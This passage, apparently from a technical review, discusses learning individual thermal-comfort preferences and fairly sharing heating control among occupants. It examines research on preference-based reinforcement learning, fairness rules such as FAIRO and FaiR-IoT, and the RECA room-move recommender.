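Q(wait) = −(1 − ω) × 5 − ω × 1 = −5 + 4ω

Heating is better when ω is below about 0.57, so the same four estimates work for people with weights of 0.3 and 0.8. In practice, the estimates also depend on ω, because it affects what the controller will do later. The network therefore takes ω as an input, and the policy is trained on randomly drawn weights to cover the whole range.

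Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy like this without giving it a reward function. A teacher compared short stretches of behaviour, each time under stated weights, such as 70% for cost and 30% for battery life. The program fitted a score for each objective to these comparisons and trained the policy on the scores. One test problem was an energy store that had to limit both electricity costs and the number of discharges, which wear out the equipment. Another was a car on a three-lane highway, with rewards for speed, staying in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions.

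In both problems, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on average across the weights than one trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. The teacher was a program that computed its answers from the true reward, so the answers couldn't contain anything that reward lacked, and the result isn't evidence that comparisons capture something about people that a formula misses. The policy presumably scored higher because the learned reward was easier to train on. Mu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it kept the car from concentrating on speed early in training.

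The teacher also answered far more questions than a person could. Each round used 300 pairs of behaviours under each of 10 sets of weights, for a total of 3,000 answers. A manufacturer could collect these answers in simulation, so that each user would only have to supply the weights.

Since weights can't represent a preferred temperature, the policy also needs each user's comfort band as an input. Training must then cover more combinations. With five values each for the weight, the centre of the band and its width, there are 125, compared with five for the weight alone.

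A policy that handles many trade-offs well in one building may handle them badly in another. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) built simulated buildings to test this. The two objectives were to stay close to the user's temperature setting and to keep the cost of energy low. Their controller keeps a collection of policies for different trade-offs instead of a single policy that takes the objectives' weights as input. The main measure, expected utility, is the average score over many possible weights.

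A controller trained in a warm marine climate had an expected utility of 9,670 there, 9,580 in a hot, humid climate and 8,710 in a warm, humid one. The last 10% drop understates the change in comfort and cost, because the utility includes a fixed bonus for each zone at every step, whatever the controller does. In a separate test with five sets of wall insulation, the worst-case utility was 9,140 after training on one building and 9,150 after training on a mixture. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing buildings in training barely helps and that the controller needs information about the building it is in.

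That may be right, but some climates and buildings are harder to keep comfortable. The experiment has no controllers trained in each test climate for comparison, so we can't tell whether poor results come from a hard climate or a policy that transfers badly. It also varied the buildings but not the people. Averaging over weights would hide the difference if a policy worked well for thrifty users and badly for those who put comfort first, and both training methods did relatively poorly on comfort.

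### How many comparisons it takes

Somebody still has to find out what Ana's weight is. Most people would struggle to state it as a number, but they can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, calculated how the number of comparisons grows with the accuracy required. They assume that a person judges outcomes by a weighted sum of objectives and sometimes picks the worse one by mistake. To estimate the weights to within an error ε, with a probability of 1 − δ, the number needed is proportional to

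d × log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of objectives. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, and adding fan noise to comfort and energy takes half as many again. The steps of the printed proof actually lead to ε⁴ instead of ε², but standard results for this kind of statistical fit support the ε².

The formula shows how fast the number of questions grows, but not the number itself. For a rough number, suppose the designer wants to know how many degrees of discomfort Ana would accept to keep the heater off. Suppose also that when a question offers a discomfort 1 °C away from her break-even point, her answer is consistent with that point 88% of the time. With n questions near the break-even point, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n °C, which is 0.5 °C after four answers, 0.25 °C after 16 and 0.125 °C after 64. Many people would answer four questions, and some might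 answer 16 over a few weeks.

### Borrowing from other users' answers

A program needs fewer answers from each new person if it has already learned how people tend to differ. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start with comparisons from many people, labelled by person. A neural network called an encoder compresses each person's answers into a short list of numbers, z. The fitted reward follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that each option's score also depends on z.

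The policy also takes z as an input. If the training data came only from people with Ana's or Ben's preferences, z would mainly encode which type a person is, and one choice between 21 °C and 25 °C would almost identify the type. The designer doesn't have to name the types or list the objectives. Training also penalises moving z away from a standard distribution without good evidence, so the estimate of z stays uncertain for somebody who has answered few questions. The answers need to be labelled by person, because pooling unlabelled answers would favour the majority.

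The fitted rewards can vary widely in scale from person to person. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, and if someone always answers consistently, the program can keep enlarging those differences without making the fit worse. A policy trained for everyone at once might then serve mainly the people whose rewards have the largest scale. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that state to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. In their tests, this improved the robots' success rates. In a heating controller, though, it would hide the fact that one person may suffer more than another at the same temperature.

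The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a user's preferred goal in a maze, put a box or a bowl where the user wanted it, or tidy a kitchen. In the maze, a reward fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons led to a policy that went to the wrong place for every user. The policy with z did almost as well as one given the true goal. These tasks are easier to judge than heating, because a user can see at once whether the bowl is in the right place.

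The program can pick the questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about z. Asking about 21 °C and 25 °C separates Ana from Ben, whereas asking about 23 °C and 35 °C reveals nothing because everyone prefers 23 °C. With questions chosen this way, the robots reached the same success rate with half as many answers.

The problem gets harder with more kinds of user, as it did for the home that recognized its occupants. In tests on language data, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly with two kinds of user and 61% with four, while a single pooled reward predicted 50% and 53%. The method tolerated some careless answers and still beat the pooled reward when a quarter of a user's answers were reversed. All the users were simulated because, as Poddar and colleagues point out, large collections of comparisons from people with different preferences don't yet exist.

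### People unlike anyone in training

An encoder trained on people like Ana and Ben may fail for somebody who likes 17 °C. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study this problem for transformers that predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that for some unfamiliar people the prediction stays wrong even with unlimited examples.

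The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer, which averages a person's choices and converts that average into a reward with a fixed linear rule learned in training. But the average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of the preference. Once somebody picks the warmer room almost every time, a stronger preference hardly changes the average. A rule that suits people with mild preferences is therefore inaccurate for people with strong ones.

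A program can recover a person's weights from choices alone if it refits its model to each person, and Cherukuri and Lala's calculation relies on this. Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but the proof rules it out only for a program that uses a fixed rule.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. In the standard model they use, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, Δ, until it reaches one of two limits. If z is now +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and t is the response time, then

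Δ = (average z) / (2 × average t)

When the difference doubles from 4 to 8, the average time a person takes to choose halves from 0.12 to 0.06 time units, but their choices barely change. They pick the better option 98% of the time with a difference of 4 and almost every time with a difference of 8.

The researchers tested this on choices between pairs of snacks by 42 people. After 16 examples from someone unlike the people in training, the transformer predicted further choices with 63% accuracy without response times and 71% with them. For people like those in training, response times raised accuracy from 68% to 71%. Response times helped more with unfamiliar people, though the accuracy was still modest.

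A thermostat app would have trouble using response times. Someone who takes a minute to answer may be undecided or busy with something else. The theory also averages the times of several people with identical preferences, which isn't possible in a home. The delay before an override might be a better signal, since Kane and Sharma found that people act sooner after larger temperature changes, but it would reflect differences in patience as well as comfort.

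### One question a day

*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* describes a method that requires much less from the occupant, who says each evening whether that day was better than the day before. The program uses the answers to tune a predictive controller that plans 16 hours ahead.

The program adjusts the lowest daytime temperature, between 20 and 26 °C, and the heating price above which the controller lets the temperature fall to 20 °C to save money. Every morning, it picks the settings that could bring the largest improvement over the day before under at least one of the utility functions that fit the past answers reasonably well. This makes it try settings it has little information about. It also takes the outdoor temperature into account, because heating costs less on a mild day whatever the settings.

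Over two simulated months, the method improved the occupant's utility by up to 23% compared with a standard controller, using about 60 yes-or-no answers. It adapted to both of the paper's simulated occupants, one cost-minded and one comfort-minded.

The comfort-minded occupant is a strange person, however. Part of their discomfort is

100 × (T_in − (T_out + 20))²

where T_in and T_out are the average indoor and outdoor temperatures. This term favours 15 °C indoors when it is −5 °C outside, and 25 °C when it is 5 °C. The other part of the discomfort is PPD, which can't exceed 100, and a mismatch of one degree in the first part already costs that much. People do wear warmer clothes in cold weather, but few of them change their ideal temperature by a full degree for every degree outdoors. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of including the weather.

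The researchers say their method could tune other kinds of controller. It would suit a weight-conditioned policy well, because the program could change the weight or the comfort band each morning and the policy would respond without retraining.

### Predicting how a person feels

All these methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same for a while, but someone with a fever or just in from the snow has different needs from the day before. A personal comfort model can detect this change if its inputs include the person's skin temperature or heart rate. Ihianle and colleagues used the same reward formula for all 14 participants, with a separate model in it for each person.

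Apart from the models' low kappa scores, the main weakness of that study was the lack of a real heating system. A controller warms the air, the air warms the skin, and the model takes skin temperature as input. Skin temperatures recorded in one set of conditions don't show what they would have been if the controller had acted differently. A trial with real equipment would have to test all of these steps together.

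A new user's model also has very little data to learn from. One solution is to begin with the group average and move towards the person's own votes as they arrive. If votes from one person have a variance of s² and people's averages have a variance of τ², the best weight on the person's own average after n votes is

n / (n + s²/τ²)

The survey by Gauthier and colleagues suggests variances of about 0.72 and 0.28, so the weight is n / (n + 2.6). Suppose the group's ideal temperature is 23 °C and Ben's votes point to 25 °C. The estimate of his ideal temperature is 24.1 °C after three votes and 24.6 °C after ten, so it enters his comfort band almost immediately. This assumes his votes are independent and come from a typical range of conditions; ten votes from one unusually cold afternoon would be much less informative.

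### Newcomers, changing preferences and privacy

The methods ask for different kinds of effort and go wrong in different ways.

| Method | Needed from each person | On the first day | When preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing occupants | Ordinary use of the controls | Treats the person as a mixture of known people | Follows small changes, but may take a large one for a new person |
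| Weight-conditioned policy | Their weights | Works at once if the weights are right | The person has to change the weights |
| Encoder trained on other users | A few comparisons | Treats the person as typical | Needs new comparisons |
| Transformer reading examples | Perhaps 16 choices, ideally with response times | Needs examples first | Needs newer examples |
| Daily comparison | One answer a day | Starts from scratch | Old answers still count fully |
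| Personal comfort model | Votes, and often body-sensor data | Needs a group model to start from | Needs new votes, unless body sensors reveal the change |

A home that identifies its occupants can assign a very high probability to the wrong person when a newcomer arrives. Suppose a guest keeps the room at 17 °C. If the home has only Ana's and Ben's profiles, Bayes' rule gives Ana a probability above 99.9%, because 17 °C is unlikely for Ana but far less likely for Ben. The home in the 2021 paper detects the mismatch only at the end of the episode. A designer could include an "unknown person" with a wide temperature distribution from the start. With a mean of 23 °C, a standard deviation of 4 °C and a starting probability of 10%, the unknown person's probability would be about 49% after one reading of 17 °C and 80% after two. The home could then use a cautious default or ask who is there.

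When preferences drift, the controller needs a rule for how much old feedback to discard. Suppose Ana's ideal temperature rises by 0.05 °C a day as winter ends, she votes once a day, and each vote is off by about 2.5 °C in a random direction. Averaging her last five votes gives a typical error of 1.1 °C, mostly from noise. Averaging the last 60 gives 1.5 °C, mostly because the old votes are out of date. Averaging about 17 gives the smallest error, 0.7 °C. A program that gives every past answer equal weight, as the daily-comparison method does, will adapt to her changing preference more slowly as the months pass.

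The home that recognizes its occupants adapts much faster, since each episode replaces half of the old profile. If Ana's ideal moves from 21 °C to 22 °C, her profile reaches 21.9 °C after three episodes. But this speed also makes the profile more vulnerable to identification errors. If the home mistakes a visitor who likes 22 °C for Ana, her profile moves from 21 °C to 21.5 °C in one evening.

Weights or a comfort band reveal little about a person and can stay on the thermostat. To train the encoder, the manufacturer needs a central collection of answers labelled by person, but the trained encoder could run in the home. Body sensors reveal much more, because a heart rate recorded all day can indicate illness, sleep and stress as well as comfort.

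Recognizing people from temperature and humidity requires no cameras, and Suman and colleagues mention privacy as a reason to avoid them. But the system still has to detect what the occupant is doing, and it keeps a record of who was home and when. It also profiles guests without asking them. A designer could keep the profiles on the device and delete any that have matched nobody for a month.

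## Serving people who share a space and disagree

When Ana and Ben are home together, no temperature suits them both, however accurately the controller has learned their preferences. Each person's reward measures only that person's comfort, so the designer has to add a rule for weighing one person's discomfort against another's.

### Four rules for one thermostat

Suppose three Anas and one Ben share an office. The simplest rule is to minimize their total discomfort. As in the earlier example, this leads to 22 °C, which is two degrees too cold for Ben. Minimizing the worst-off person's discomfort leads to 23 °C instead, where everyone is one degree outside their band and the total doubles from 2 degrees to 4.

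Economists often multiply people's gains instead, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. A gain is the improvement over what happens if people can't agree. Suppose it is summer and, without an agreement, the cooling stays off and the room stays at 28 °C. Each Ana would be six degrees too warm and Ben two degrees too warm, so at a temperature T between 22 and 24 °C, the product of the four gains is

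(28 − T)³ × (T − 22)

The product of the gains is largest at 23.5 °C. Ben does well because 22 °C is as bad for him as the uncooled room, so at that temperature his gain is zero, which makes the product zero. In winter, if the room would otherwise be at 16 °C, Ben has more to gain from heating than the Anas do, and the best temperature falls to 22 °C.

People can also take turns. Suppose each of the four chooses the temperature for one day and picks the edge of their band nearest to the others' bands.

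| Rule | Temperature | Each Ana, degrees outside band | Ben, degrees outside band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 22 °C | 0 | 2 |
| Worst-off person first | 23 °C | 1 | 1 |
| Largest product of gains (summer) | 23.5 °C | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Taking turns | 22 °C for three days, 24 °C for one | 0.5 on average | 1.5 on average |

Holding the room at 22.5 °C every day would produce the same averages as taking turns. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, the steady temperature is better for everyone. If any temperature outside the band is equally bad, taking turns is much better, because Ana is comfortable on three days out of four and Ben on one, whereas nobody is comfortable at 22.5 °C. Taking turns therefore makes most sense when people prefer some good days to many mediocre ones.

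### Comparing discomfort, and exaggerating it

Minimizing the total assumes that a degree outside the band is equally bad for everyone. If it is four times as bad for Ben, perhaps because he has poor circulation, the total between 22 and 24 °C becomes

3(T − 22) + 4(24 − T) = 30 − T

and the best temperature rises to 24 °C. That is a reasonable result if the factor of four is real. But the controller would choose the same temperature if Ben had made it up.

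A rule that puts the worst-off person first requires the designer to know who is worst off, but not how many people are on each side. If 99 people shared Ana's preferences and only Ben disagreed, the temperature would still be 23 °C. Ben can exploit the rule by claiming that his band starts at 26 °C, which moves the midpoint between the two bands to 24 °C.

The product of gains doesn't require comparing people's discomfort. If Ben doubles all his numbers, every product doubles and the best temperature stays the same. But he can benefit from understating some kinds of discomfort, because he then seems to need the agreement less. In the summer example, if he claims to be comfortable up to 27 °C, the uncooled room seems only one degree too warm for him, and the rule gives him 24 °C.

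Taking turns doesn't require any comparison either, and Ben can't get more turns by complaining. But rooms hold heat, so he could set the thermostat to 28 °C at the end of his day and keep the next person's morning warm. The rule also gives someone who barely notices the temperature as many days as someone who suffers from it.

Many systems average people's requested temperatures. If three people ask for 21 °C and Ben asks for 25 °C, the average is 22 °C, but Ben can raise it to 24 °C by asking for 33 °C. Using the median prevents this because it stays at 21 °C whatever Ben asks for, but it also ignores his honest requests.

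Even honest users pull an override-based reward towards their own preferences if they adjust the thermostat more readily than others. A designer can limit this effect by capping how much any one person's feedback counts per day, but the cap will also apply to someone who really is in distress.

### Counting sensitivity as well as preference

Two people may like the same temperature but differ in how much they mind the room being warmer or cooler. Jung and Jazizadeh (2019), in *Comparative assessment of HVAC control strategies using personal thermal comfort*, tested whether a controller should account for this difference. For each simulated person, they used comfort votes to draw a curve giving the probability of comfort at each temperature. A steep curve means the person is sensitive to temperature changes.

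Suppose raising the temperature from 21 to 21.5 °C increases one person's probability of comfort from 48% to 72% and reduces another's from 50% to 40%. The first person gains 24 percentage points and the second loses 10, so the controller should raise the temperature. This applies the smallest-total rule to probabilities instead of degrees.

Jung and Jazizadeh compared this strategy with two others. One started from an energy-saving temperature and followed the majority vote for warmer or cooler. The other minimized the total gap between the room temperature and each person's preferred temperature, which means choosing the median preference. They tested all three on groups of two to five people with curves from real votes, and on groups of two to ten people with curves generated from published models.

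The strategy that accounted for sensitivity generally gave the highest average probability of comfort, though its advantage shrank as groups grew. The majority vote often stopped near the starting temperature. In one set of tests with pairs of people that started at 28 °C, the majority vote ended at 24 or 25 °C for 80% of the pairs, while the strategy that accounted for sensitivity most often ended at 22 °C. Finer thermostat steps made little difference.

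The abstract reports that sensitivity changed the temperature setting "in 86% of cases". Each case is a statistical comparison between two strategies across all the groups of one size, not a room. The settings differed significantly in 29 of the 48 comparisons based on real votes (60%) and 105 of the 108 based on synthesized votes (97%), or 134 of 156 overall. The rate is higher for synthesized votes partly because there are more groups. The 15 synthesized people can form 6,435 groups of seven, and with that many groups even a tiny average change is statistically significant. The groups also share members, so they aren't independent evidence.

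As printed, the rule uses sensitivity only when the votes for warmer and cooler balance. With three Anas and one Ben, the votes never balance, so Ben loses however steep his curve is. Jung and Jazizadeh also rescaled every curve to run from 0% to 100%, which assumes that everyone's best temperature is equally good for them. Somebody who votes "uncomfortable" after the slightest change will get a steep curve, so this strategy also rewards exaggeration.

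They left fairness to future research but mentioned a proposal by Shin and colleagues to vary the temperature over time, so that everyone gets what they want at least some of the time.

### Learning how much weight each person gets

Elmalaki's FaiR-IoT learns to share out influence in this way. It has three layers of reinforcement learning, and the first two work separately for each person.

The first layer follows one person. In the smart-house version, it reads the room temperature and the person's activity every six minutes and learns which thermostat setting to request. It waits before calculating the reward from PMV because the room and the person take time to respond. It keeps learning, so it can adapt to changes in that person's preferences.

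The second layer adjusts the timing. It lengthens, shortens or keeps two intervals, the time between actions and the time before the first layer judges their effect, and receives a positive reward if performance improves. This is how FaiR-IoT handles differences between people. (The paper's abstract swaps the terms for variation within and between people, but its body uses them correctly.)

The third layer gives each person's request a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with the weights adding up to 1. If three people request 22, 23 and 26 °C and their weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the result is 23.4 °C. It then reports the setting it actually used to the first-layer learners, so that they don't associate people's reactions with a setting that nobody experienced. Its reward is

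(1 − ζ) × (change in comfort) + ζ × (change in fairness)

where ζ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of fairness. To measure fairness, the program averages each person's weight over time, counting recent weights more, and divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The smaller this number, the more evenly people have shared control.

In the driver-assistance experiment, Elmalaki tested only the first two layers. The system warned three simulated drivers, one moderate, one aggressive and one slow, when they risked hitting the car ahead. It learned the best timing for the aggressive and slow drivers and the second-best for the moderate one, and it adapted when a different driver took over. The differences in results between timings may be partly noise. For the moderate driver, with the same evaluation interval, acting every 3 seconds gave the best result of all and acting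 every 3.25 seconds gave the worst. A car has one driver, so this experiment involved no conflict between users.

The smart house had three simulated occupants with different daily routines. Without the fairness term, the third layer gave all the weight to the occupant who spent the most time at home. Elmalaki suggests that this maximized average comfort because that person was there for more of the hours counted. But the third layer's state contained only the weights, not who was home. Adding presence to the state would let the controller serve the others when that occupant was out, without any fairness term.

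With ζ at 0.5, the weights moved between the three people, and the fairness measure improved about thirtyfold. It measures how evenly they shared control, not comfort. With three Anas and one Ben, equal weights would get a perfect score. But the average request would be 22 °C, the same temperature the smallest-total rule chooses, and Ben would be two degrees too cold every day.

The abstract also reports a 40–60% improvement over non-personalized systems. It mentions both applications, but the figures behind this claim come only from the house. The performance score, which combined the average size of PMV with its variability, was 41.7% and 58.96% better than with fixed settings of 70 and 76 °F (about 21 and 24 °C). FaiR-IoT spent most of its time at these two settings and gained by switching between them, so a simple timetable might have captured some of the benefit. Elmalaki calls the resulting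 PMV range of −1 to 1 acceptable, although the paper recommends −0.5 to 0.5.

### Keeping track of who has been satisfied

A fairer measure would record what happened to people rather than how much control they had. *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) does this by keeping running counts, for each person, of the steps at which the thermostat setting was close to what they wanted and the steps at which it wasn't.

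At each step, the program finds the person whose record differs most from the others', whether it is better or worse. A separate learner for that person then raises, lowers or keeps their weight in the average request, until somebody else has the most unusual record and their learner takes over. The reward is split equally between making the records more alike and comfort. The comfort half is needed because four people who were never satisfied would have identical records.

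Zhao and colleagues simulated three people in separate rooms of a house with one heating and cooling system. Everyone wanted 77 °F (25 °C) when relaxing, 72 °F (22 °C) during housework, 67 °F (19 °C) when working and 62 °F (17 °C) when asleep. Conflicts therefore arose because people were doing different things, not because they had lasting preferences like Ana's or Ben's. A person counted as satisfied if the setting was within 2.5 °F (1.4 °C) of what they wanted.

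The table shows the range across the three rooms for three of the methods. The last column, calculated from the paper's reported means and variances, is the average of PMV squared, so lower is better.

| Method | Share of steps satisfied | Average squared PMV |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the requests | 45–51% | 0.50–0.57 |
| FAIRO | 64–65% | 0.61–0.68 |
| Taking turns | 70–79% | 0.70–0.73 |

FAIRO produced by far the most equal satisfaction. But the least satisfied person under turn-taking was more satisfied than the most satisfied person under FAIRO, so by this measure all three people would be better off taking turns. A designer who prioritized the worst-off person would also choose turn-taking, so FAIRO is the best of the three methods only if equality matters for its own sake.

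The order reverses in the last column, where averaging does best in every room. Satisfaction is all-or-nothing and depends on the thermostat setting, so a compromise between someone who is asleep and someone who is relaxing satisfies neither. PMV depends on the conditions in the room and scores a small miss better than a large one. The simulated turns also lasted only six minutes, too short for most houses to warm up or cool down, so someone could count as satisfied when the setting was right but the room's temperature was not.

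FAIRO improved fairness by an average of 35.36% across three applications, including dividing scarce water between households and choosing when a class should use virtual reality. This percentage measures how evenly people took turns at having the record most like everyone else's, not how comfortable they were. The water results are more encouraging, because FAIRO met at least 80% of a household's demand in 53.5% of steps, slightly more than the 51.7% achieved by having households take turns.

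Zhao and Elmalaki's follow-up, *FinA* (2023), focuses on the harm that decisions cause. They argue that past experiences shape what people consider fair, and they define five versions of fairness that cover immediate and lasting harm. Under such a rule, Ben might get some priority the week after he spends a week in a cold room. The designer would still have to decide how long that week should affect the controller's decisions.

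The researchers' more recent work is on language models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining groups' preferences when training is spread across the groups. *APPA* (2026) compares methods on a fairness index and the lowest alignment score, which measure the two goals that conflict in the FAIRO results. A thermostat designer could usefully report the same two measures.

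*OccuReward* (2026), from the Politecnico di Torino, uses a language model to help shape building-control rewards for fairness between demographic groups, with simulated occupants based on the ASHRAE comfort database. Fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness between individuals. For example, if Ana's and Ben's preferences were each as common among men as among women, a room at 21 °C would treat the sexes equally but leave everyone with Ben's preference three degrees too cold.

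### Giving people different temperatures

Sometimes the designer can avoid the conflict by using personal heating and cooling devices. If Ana, who prefers 22 °C, has a fan that makes her feel up to two degrees cooler, and Ben, who prefers 24 °C, has a heater that makes him feel up to two degrees warmer, any room temperature from 22 to 24 °C suits both. The main system can then save energy by holding 22 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. If each device changes how its user feels by only one degree, the room has to stay at exactly 23 °C. Weaker devices reduce the conflict but don't remove it.

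The main system and the devices need to work together, or the heater may counteract the air conditioning. *Energy-efficient personalized thermal comfort control in office buildings* (2022) gives the main system and the personal devices separate learners and trains them to cooperate. In simulations using real-world data, this reduced the average deviation from comfort by 64–72% and energy use by 0.7–4.2% compared with other methods. One would expect a large gain in comfort and a small energy saving from devices that heat or cool a person rather than a room.

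A large room with several air-conditioning units can also have different temperatures in different places. In *Personalizing Individual Comfort in the Group Setting*, Laftchiev, Romeres and Nikovski (2021) studied an open-plan office in Japan with five units and 39 desk sensors. Over ten days in August 2019, 18 people made 136 requests to change a unit's setting. The researchers used the data to learn how the five settings affected the temperature at each desk, and then calculated the best combination of settings.

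On average, the calculated temperature at each desk was within about 0.5 °C of that user's estimated preference. With all five units set to 27 °C, the users' average preference, the error was about 1.1 °C. These figures come from applying the learned model to recorded data. They show what the units could probably do, but nobody in the office experienced the new settings, so the study didn't test whether people would have been happier.

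The preference estimates are also uncertain. Every user's comfort model started out the same and changed only when that user made a request, and some people made only one request in ten days. The model for such a person is still mostly the default, so a small error at their desk doesn't mean they would be comfortable.

Laftchiev and colleagues deliberately ignored the temperature that people requested and recorded only that they were uncomfortable under the current conditions. They note that users may ask for more heating or cooling than they want in order to get a faster result. Ignoring the requested temperature also removes the benefit of asking for 33 °C, although people could still gain influence by making more requests.

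### Advising people to move

If the room can't suit both Ana and Ben, one of them could work somewhere else. *A multi-task deep reinforcement learning-based recommender system* (Xia, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-week test of RECA, a system that gives this kind of advice, in two office buildings with 10 and 13 participants. Every hour, RECA could suggest that people move to another room or change the thermostat by about 2 °F (1.1 °C), and they were free to refuse.

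RECA estimated each person's comfort from room sensors and thermal images of their face, using a model trained on their own feedback. *RECA*, an earlier paper on the same system (Xia, Wei and colleagues, 2023), defines a reward that combines energy use, air quality and comfort. The comfort term averages comfort over all occupants, so it follows the smallest-total rule. Moving people makes that rule less harsh, because the controller can improve the average by separating Ana and Ben instead of giving up one person's comfort for the other's.

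Xia and colleagues observed this pattern repeatedly and call it "group disbanding". In one example, two people with different preferences shared a room. One accepted a suggestion to move, the other then changed the thermostat, and both became more comfortable. The room they had shared also used less energy.

When the researchers prioritized comfort and air quality, the system that could also suggest moving people improved comfort by 21% more in one building and 11% more in the other than a version that could only suggest thermostat changes. The thermostat-only version was tuned for air quality, so the tuning may explain part of the difference. A second test weighted energy, comfort and air quality equally and used a thermostat-only version tuned for comfort. The advantage in comfort was then 7% and 9%, which is probably a better estimate of what moving people adds.

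Both estimates depend partly on simulation. Xia and colleagues couldn't measure how comfortable people who moved would have been if they had stayed, so they simulated what would have happened without any advice. The study had 23 participants and lasted four weeks, so its results are promising but don't reliably predict what would happen in other offices.

When energy had priority, the system sometimes brought people together instead, to cut heating, cooling and lighting in the rooms they left. In one example, the shared room suited one person better than their old room but suited the other person worse. The same kind of advice can therefore resolve a conflict or create one, depending on the weights the building manager chooses.

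To handle conflicting requests, the system also waited an hour after someone accepted a suggested thermostat change before suggesting one to anyone else in that room. In effect, this is first come, first served, which favours people who check their screens often.

RECA learned to stop making suggestions that people kept rejecting, and the number of accepted suggestions rose by 80% after it was retrained halfway through the study. This makes the advice less annoying, but it could also shift the burden of moving onto whoever is most obliging. If Ben always agrees to move and Ana never does, the system will learn to ask Ben. The reward includes the comfort he gains in the new room but not the trouble of packing up his desk, so a designer should also track how often each person moves.

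People can move only if they have somewhere suitable to go. Xia and colleagues point out that their buildings had plenty of shared space and that few employees would follow advice to go and sit in their boss's office. At home, Ben may be able to take his laptop to a warmer room, but moving is harder to suggest if he and Ana share a bedroom.
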